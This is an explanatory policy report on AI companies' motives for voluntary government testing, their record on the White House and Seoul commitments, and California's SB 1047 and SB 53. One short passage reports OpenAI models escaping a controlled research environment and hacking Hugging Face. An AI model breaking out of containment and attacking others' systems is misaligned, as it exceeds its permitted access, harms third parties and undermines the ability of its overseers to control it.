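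These documents show that OpenAI regarded voluntary testing as something it could trade for lighter state regulation, but not that it joined for that reason. The company signed its first agreement with the US institute in August 2024, more than six months before it proposed the trade to the White House. It was still submitting models in September 2026, although Congress had not granted relief from state regulation. OpenAI may have hoped for such a reward from the beginning, but it did not make the reward a condition of taking part.

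Protection from liability could be worth more to a developer than relief from reporting rules, since a single catastrophe could lead to claims larger than any fine. OpenAI separately backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would provide such protection. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met other conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that these harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, even where a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who works on government relations for the company, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

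A developer that has passed a government evaluation can tell a court that it took care. But liability can also be a reason to avoid testing. If the testers warned the developer of a danger and it released the model anyway, a plaintiff could much more easily argue that it was reckless. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has good reason to ask for legal protection before it submits to tests, as OpenAI did.

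### Shaping the law that comes

A company that considers a law inevitable may still volunteer to influence what the law requires, for example by establishing a practice that legislators later copy. In the table's fourth row, volunteering doesn't change the chance of a law but cuts the law's cost to the company from 100 to 60, and the company is still better off.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how the AI industry influences American policy. The researchers held 17 online interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European or British policy specialists. The researchers did not approach anyone then working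 for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings with officials, in 13. Ten named influence through academia, and nine named information management, such as withholding details about a model. Seven named the status policymakers grant to technical experts and well-known executives, and seven named influence through the media.

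The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues considered voluntary commitments a form of agenda-setting. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, because it would avoid new compliance costs while competitors with laxer practices would have to catch up. Wei and colleagues added that such commitments can often be beneficial, and most of their interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

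The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders believed was happening, but weaker evidence of how much each channel affected policy. Its counts show how many interviews included a mention of a channel after a prompt, and the researchers recruited their small sample partly through people they knew. The interviews also took place half a year before the first American testing agreements, so the experts could not have been describing those.

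Later studies used documents instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. Narratives that portray regulation as red tape or a threat to innovation were among the most common. This agrees with the earlier emphasis on agenda-setting. But the count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and the presence of an argument in the news doesn't prove that it changed a rule.

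*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Businesses should have supplied the most if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. The paper found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone, which fits the interviews, where only one expert mentioned overloading officials with information. The analysis doesn't show what companies achieve in private meetings, where Wei and colleagues reported that many supporters of regulation become much less supportive.

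Government testing of unreleased models gives a company regular contact with officials on the technical questions where they most depend on the company's knowledge. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A developer that helps CAISI decide what counts as a dangerous result could have more influence over a future law than one that only writes to the agency. Shaping later rules is therefore a plausible motive for every company in the scheme, though it is also the hardest motive to distinguish from ordinary technical cooperation.

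### Burdening rivals

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is closely related to the classic account of regulatory capture, in which established companies support strict rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues trace that account to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work.

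Voluntary testing is a poor way to exclude rivals, since they can decline to take part. It could still favour large companies if participation brought privileges. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes this argument about the executive order of June 2026, under which developers and officials together choose "trusted partners" for early access to the most capable models. It argues that leading companies could use this arrangement to gain legitimacy from the government and keep competitors out. The article bases this on the companies' incentives and the order's vague wording, and cites no document in which a company states such an aim.

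The best-known accusation of this kind concerns binding rules. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

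Dario Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense.

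That answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, because most of them buy access to models rather than build frontier models. It is less convincing on competition, because the companies most likely to threaten Anthropic's position are those rich enough to train a frontier model, and its proposed federal rules would cover many of them. A new developer that trained a large enough model could fall under the rules before it had any revenue, because research spending counts too.

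The size of the advantage depends on how compliance costs grow with a company's size. Besides the risk reports and outside evaluators, Anthropic would require regular security tests and a programme to protect models from theft. Much of that work costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If it cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a developer just over the $500 million line would spend about 10% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, which was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), would spend less than 0.1%. The framework's fines, by contrast, would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

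Sacks repeated the charge that August, while the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker in a post that Anthropic tried to make proposals that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then warned that an AI regulator would resemble a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences, with long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn largely took Amodei's side but accepted that large companies usually find compliance easier. He pointed to San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 places to eat even though food safety rules probably favour the big chains. The comparison understates the difficulty for AI, where entering the market takes billions of dollars and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

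That cost of entry is also an argument against Sacks. If a training run already costs a billion dollars, a rule that adds a few per cent will seldom decide whether a newcomer can compete. An economist made this point to Wei and colleagues. Only three of their 17 interviews touched on competition, and most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Another interviewee doubted that AI companies wanted regulatory barriers, since they were not yet making money from their products, but Anthropic's revenue has since made that reason out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

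On this evidence, Anthropic's rules could give it some advantage over mid-sized challengers, but there is little sign that it seeks them for that purpose. A company trying to protect its lead would have no obvious reason to propose the exemption, although Anthropic gave up very little by exempting companies that pose no threat to it. Sacks's accusation is stronger for rules that would stop developers from releasing open-weight models, because those developers could lose their main way of competing. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for them.

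### Expertise, contracts and customers' trust

Companies can gain from testing even if no law is expected. Lyon and Maxwell found that companies joined the American climate programmes for modest practical benefits. Johnson & Johnson, for example, received technical advice and a database for comparing the running costs of electric motors. Government can offer AI developers tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and such tests are much harder to get elsewhere than those benefits. A company can hire a former weapons scientist, but the scientist is not allowed to share classified knowledge with it.

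Lehane's request for classified threat intelligence shows that OpenAI valued the government's help in 2025. UK AISI has also helped OpenAI and Anthropic by finding vulnerabilities in their models. Access to expertise is probably reason enough for a developer to cooperate on biological and nuclear risks, but it explains less about cooperation on cyberattack risks, because the companies employ many cybersecurity specialists of their own.

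Government contracts are a more obvious commercial reward, and Lehane asked for easier access to them in the same proposal. In his 2025 statement, Amodei listed Anthropic's two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and the use of its model, Claude, on classified networks, but he did not connect either to the testing agreement. Participation has not guaranteed good treatment. Anthropic had worked with the US institute for almost two years when the government ordered it in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to its best models.

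Government testing might also reassure customers such as banks and hospitals, which cannot easily check a model for serious security risks themselves. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies want "to look good". Lyon and Maxwell describe chemical companies that asked the US environmental agency to recognise their voluntary pollution cuts, after public reports of their emissions had damaged their reputations.

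Customers can usually see that an AI company takes part in testing but not how well its models did, so a careful developer and a careless one get the same credit. This weakens the incentive to do well on the tests. In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the public's poor opinion of AI as a "crisis of trust" and thought companies would overcome it by delivering real benefits, such as cures for diseases. That suggests he did not expect testing alone to improve Anthropic's reputation much.

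### Concern about the risks

Some people at these companies believe their products could cause a disaster and want outsiders to check them. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies may be "very much on board" with putting public health and safety first. Another thought sincere support for regulation could still serve people with more selfish goals. A company's safety researchers and its lobbyists may want the same agreement for different reasons.

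Recent events have given the companies reason to worry about what AI can do. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 it disrupted an espionage campaign whose attackers used AI to coordinate their hacking, and that its Mythos Preview model later found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

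Such a pause is better evidence of concern than a statement, because a company that delays a model loses time against its competitors. The evidence is still imperfect, because OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to be seen acting firmly after its models had broken into another company's systems. The strongest evidence would be a company accepting a test result that hurt its business when no one outside knew of the result, but such cases are almost impossible to find because the results are secret.

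### Why would a company ask for a binding law?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for compulsory testing, and Amodei has compared AI models to aircraft and drugs, whose makers must pass safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Companies that volunteered only to forestall legislation would not ask for it. The forestalling model can explain some of this, but only with different assumptions about what a law would do.

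A company may think it can no longer prevent a law. Suppose the law has a 0.9 chance of passing whatever the company does, but cooperating would cut the law's cost to the company from 100 to 60. If cooperating costs 15, it lowers the company's expected total cost from 90 to 69. The company might then propose the law itself, so that legislators start from its draft.

A federal law could also save a company money. If it cost a developer 30 but displaced state laws that would otherwise cost 60, the developer would be 30 better off. *L'* would then be negative, and anything that made the law more likely would benefit the developer. This reasoning fits OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint but fits Anthropic's framework less well, because its preemption is much narrower.

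A binding law also solves the free-rider problem. A company that already tests its models thoroughly bears a cost that its rivals can avoid, so it may prefer a rule that makes them all pay. Both selfish and public-spirited companies could want this. A company worried about a catastrophe has even more reason to want such a rule, because an accident at a careless rival would harm the public and damage the whole industry's reputation.

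OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A year earlier, it had asked the state to accept its existing commitments as compliance. The attack may have alarmed OpenAI's leaders, but it also made legislation more likely, so a company concerned only with its own costs would also have had reason to ask for regulation.

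## Do companies keep the voluntary commitments they make?

A company's promise helps a government only if the company keeps it. Leading AI companies made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 they promised to publish safety frameworks. The British government also believed the companies had agreed to let it test their models before release. Enough time has passed to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

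### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) committed companies to red-teaming by their own staff and outside experts. They would give "significant attention" to risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They would protect their models' weights, or trained parameters, by limiting access to staff who needed it and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report faults, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on what each model can do.

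The companies agreed to share information through a forum and "engage closely" with governments "as appropriate", but none promised to let a government test a model. The commitments also didn't define how much red-teaming was enough or what result should stop a release. Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

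In July, the commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a weaker new model without the promised red-teaming. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered new models more powerful than the same company's best existing one. This extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier, but the new text also weakened the testing promise. Companies had to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming had to be consistent with their contractual obligations. The White House gave no reason for these changes when it announced the new signatories, so they can't be attributed to industry influence.

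### How the companies scored

The most thorough check of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues in the 2025 proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For example, they split the security of model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted staff access.

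Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places: OpenAI (83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators), Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Of the other ten companies, IBM scored highest, with 53.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Small gaps between companies mean little, because Microsoft scored 83.3% in a longer version of the study by Wang and colleagues, which used evidence with the same cut-off date.

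Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. (The results section of the conference paper gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a maximum of 66.7%, the average could not exceed 20.8%.) The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting faults averaged 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both for their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

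The highest average score, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound. That average is inflated because companies that made no such models often received the points automatically.

### What a low score shows

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Some secrecy about weight security is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights.

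Secrecy can't explain all the low scores, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points on weight security, so other companies could probably have disclosed more. Some of the zeros may instead reflect commitments that didn't suit the company, because the White House asked much the same of every signatory, including companies that mostly don't develop models. The result on rewards for reporting faults is harder to excuse, because these schemes work best when researchers know about them.

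A high score shows that a company has published a lot of evidence of keeping its promises, but not that the promises changed what it did. A company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway, and Wang and colleagues gave credit even where its other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

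### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed the commitments, which appear in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later.

Twelve of the 20 had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some companies had started before they made the promise, since the earliest frameworks date from September 2023. xAI had published only a draft by March. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied the deadline more strictly. In a February press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025),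 it judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had broken at least part of the promise.

The table shows the position in December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
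| A related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

The same six companies had lacked a framework in March, so none of them had produced one in nine months. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in the summer of 2026.

Even a simple promise to publish can be hard to track if the checker relies on companies' own reports. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a table titled *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The table credited Z.ai with a published framework that METR didn't find. It also listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers.

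### What happened to the frameworks afterwards

Companies can weaken their frameworks after publishing them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. Some of the new versions of the pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing.

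All four companies still have a published framework, so by a simple checklist they have kept the Seoul promise. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the companies loosened theirs before anyone had seen whether they would keep it in that situation.

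Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Meta rose from a D in the winter 2025 edition to a D+, while xAI fell from a D to an F. Mistral also received an F. One reviewer considered xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no one at the company had defined authority to act on them. Months earlier, xAI had described the framework containing those thresholds as substantially implemented.

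These grades measure more than whether companies keep promises. The index also rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which none of them had promised to do at Seoul. Its findings on individual commitments are therefore more useful here than the overall grades.

### Did developers promise Britain early access?

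In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

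Little of this had happened by the following spring. Google DeepMind was the only company that had given the British institute early access, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter summarising Politico's reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee said it was "concerned" and asked the government which models the institute had tested, Computer Weekly reported. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement.

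It is doubtful that the companies had firmly agreed to give governments access to models before release. A government spokesperson, reported by China Daily, had called such access "one of the key agreements companies signed up to", but the published language is much looser. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit chair's statement, says that companies and governments "recognised the importance" of working together. A UK government press release (2023) added that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. A company could agree with both statements and still not share its next model before launch. The companies may have made firmer promises in private, but the public record does not clearly show that they broke a commitment, even though they disappointed the government.

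### How access had changed by 2026

A British minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute tests models before and after release, and the minister's total doesn't separate the two. By April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

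In 2024, Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to implement. He later described outside testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Google DeepMind moved away from such testing for a time, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the British institute access. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners accused the company of failing its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

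The 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute lists who tested each company's main model before release and who controls what the public learns. The table covers the five American developers.

| Model | Government testers named | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Testers may publish after the company's review, possibly with cuts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Results from before release need OpenAI's approval |
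| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | None; three outside firms | The company writes the summary and has the final say |
| Meta's Muse Spark | None; eight outside firms | Not specified |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | None | Not specified |

This is a large improvement on early 2024 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether the other three have improved is less clear, because a government may have tested a model without the company saying so. Google DeepMind and xAI also didn't sign their agreements with CAISI until May 2026, after these models came out.

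Companies that give outside testers early access to a model may already be using it themselves. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely. Testing before public release doesn't protect against harm from that internal use.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a framework exists and whether a company names a government tester in its system card. It is much harder for them to find out whether the company left out an unwelcome result, gave the testers enough time, or fixed the problems they found. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards report about outside tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that some testers, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. Secrecy therefore sometimes suits both the government and the company, and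 there are good reasons for it when a result describes how to build a weapon.

An independent reviewer could see the confidential evidence and tell the public whether the company had described it fairly. The 2026 index found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned such a review of its main model's safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute could not verify the companies' official reports, so it had to assume they were truthful.

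### Are promises enough for a legislator?

Whether voluntary commitments are enough depends on what a legislator wants. OpenAI and Anthropic came to let government specialists examine their leading models before release, though no law required it. But promises have not been enough to cover every capable developer. Six of the 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments had published no framework ten months after the deadline, and the commitments gave no government a way to compel them. Promises are also a poor way to secure anything that could make a company lose its lead, as the weakened pledges to pause show.

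Both versions of the White House commitments were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so the companies never presented them as a permanent substitute for law. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

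A legislator who doesn't want to prescribe tests could start by requiring disclosure. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role, and come with regular public reports. Under the White House commitments, no one could tell whether a company that published nothing had kept its word. If a law required the reports, a company that published nothing would be breaking it. Companies could still publish incomplete or overly favourable reports, so someone independent would need the power to inspect the evidence behind them.

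## How did company safety practices become state law in the US?

Frontier developers were publishing safety frameworks and test summaries before any American law required them to. California, New York and Illinois have since required parts of that practice in laws signed between September 2025 and July 2026. Many of the bill texts, company letters and committee papers are public, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what legislators changed.

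The first attempt at a state law borrowed openly from the companies. In 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced an outline bill, SB 294, that would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). Anthropic calls its own safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

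### What companies asked for in SB 1047

Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a "safety and security protocol" before training, include a way to shut the model down, test it before release, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

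On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a list of changes it wanted. It accepted the protocols themselves, which it compared to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. It had used its own framework for two product launches and considered the burden reasonable. But it objected to letting the state set standards for the protocols and sue a company for failing to meet them before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that best practices did not exist yet, so officials could easily require the wrong things.

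Anthropic wanted each developer to write and publish its own protocol. The state would act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no protocol, did not follow the one it had, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made every change on its list.

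Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after August 15 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing state agency took over its main duties |
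| Limit penalties before any harm to a few cases, such as lying about a protocol | Penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Adopted |
| Drop references to perjury | Adopted |
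| Count a modified model as new only if the extra training costs at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Fixed threshold of $10 million |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights, as a remedy, with secure storage | Bill no longer names deletion as a remedy |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors' duties reduced but not removed |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
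| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |

Legislators met eight of these ten requests at least in part. Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The matching changes came three weeks after the requests, which, together with Wiener's explanation, is strong evidence that industry shaped the text. Calvin also credits start-ups, academics and open-source developers, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone. The amendments also made the bill stricter in one area. The state would now issue binding rules for auditors and could fine those who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

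### Where the companies ended up, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own version. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and found the auditing rules ambiguous. This position fell short of the full support it had offered in July.

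OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand these risks. It also cited the White House commitments as part of the existing federal effort. Eight days later, the US AI Safety Institute announced its testing agreement with OpenAI.

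Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported. Neither company appears to have changed its position after the amendments.

Trade groups made the most direct use of voluntary commitments. In its *FLOOR ALERT* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce urged legislators to vote no on SB 1047, arguing that the country needed a national approach and that many of its members had signed the White House commitments for this reason. This is evidence that industry used voluntary promises to argue against a law, but not that companies had made the promises for that purpose. Wiener used the same promises to defend the bill. In his reply to OpenAI, covered in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds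 to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said it asked the large labs to do what they had already committed to doing.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly committee, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

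Part of Newsom's objection matches an industry argument, because the Chamber had also criticised a threshold based on computing power and cost. But he rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". A year later he signed a bill with the same computing threshold plus a revenue test, so the size threshold was probably not his decisive objection. The two bills differ much more in what they require, since SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases and its successor forbids none.

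### SB 53: what was already practice and what was new

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 on some of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

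| Duty under SB 53 | Before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most leading developers did so by choice | Large developers must follow their framework, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Leading developers did this in system cards | Large developers must do it, and may not make materially false statements |
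| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No duty under state law | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No duty under state law | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; the summaries stay confidential |
| Protect whistleblowers | General law protected employees who reported lawbreaking | Safety staff may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
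| Pay fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The first two duties largely require what companies already did, and a system card counts as the required report. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors followed, and that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

SB 53 gives only limited protection against companies weakening their safety commitments. It sets no standard for what a safety framework must contain, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Four leading companies have softened their pledges to pause development, a kind of change that SB 53 allows if the company explains it.

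Much of SB 1047 had been dropped by then: the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits, the identity checks on cloud customers and the oversight board. The fines were also smaller. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

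Legislators weakened SB 53 itself shortly before it passed. The Assembly committee's list of changes made "to address opposition concerns" includes dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower rules and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. This is unusually direct evidence of opponents' influence, because the legislature's own staff give the reason for the changes.

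It is less clear whose concerns each change addressed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for the amendments but remained opposed unless he made more. They had argued against any revenue threshold on the grounds that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so raising the threshold went against their stated request. They also failed to get a 60-day period in which companies could fix a violation without penalty.

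The final law, SB 53, is closer to what Anthropic had wanted in 2024. It allows 15 days for incident reports, leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules, lets companies redact their frameworks if they keep the full text for five years, and creates no new regulator. But it omits liability for a developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies might "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Anthropic still supported SB 53, which penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one.

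In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to count an agreement with CAISI as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). It got little of what it requested. SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. An agreement to let CAISI test models would not meet that condition by itself. OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

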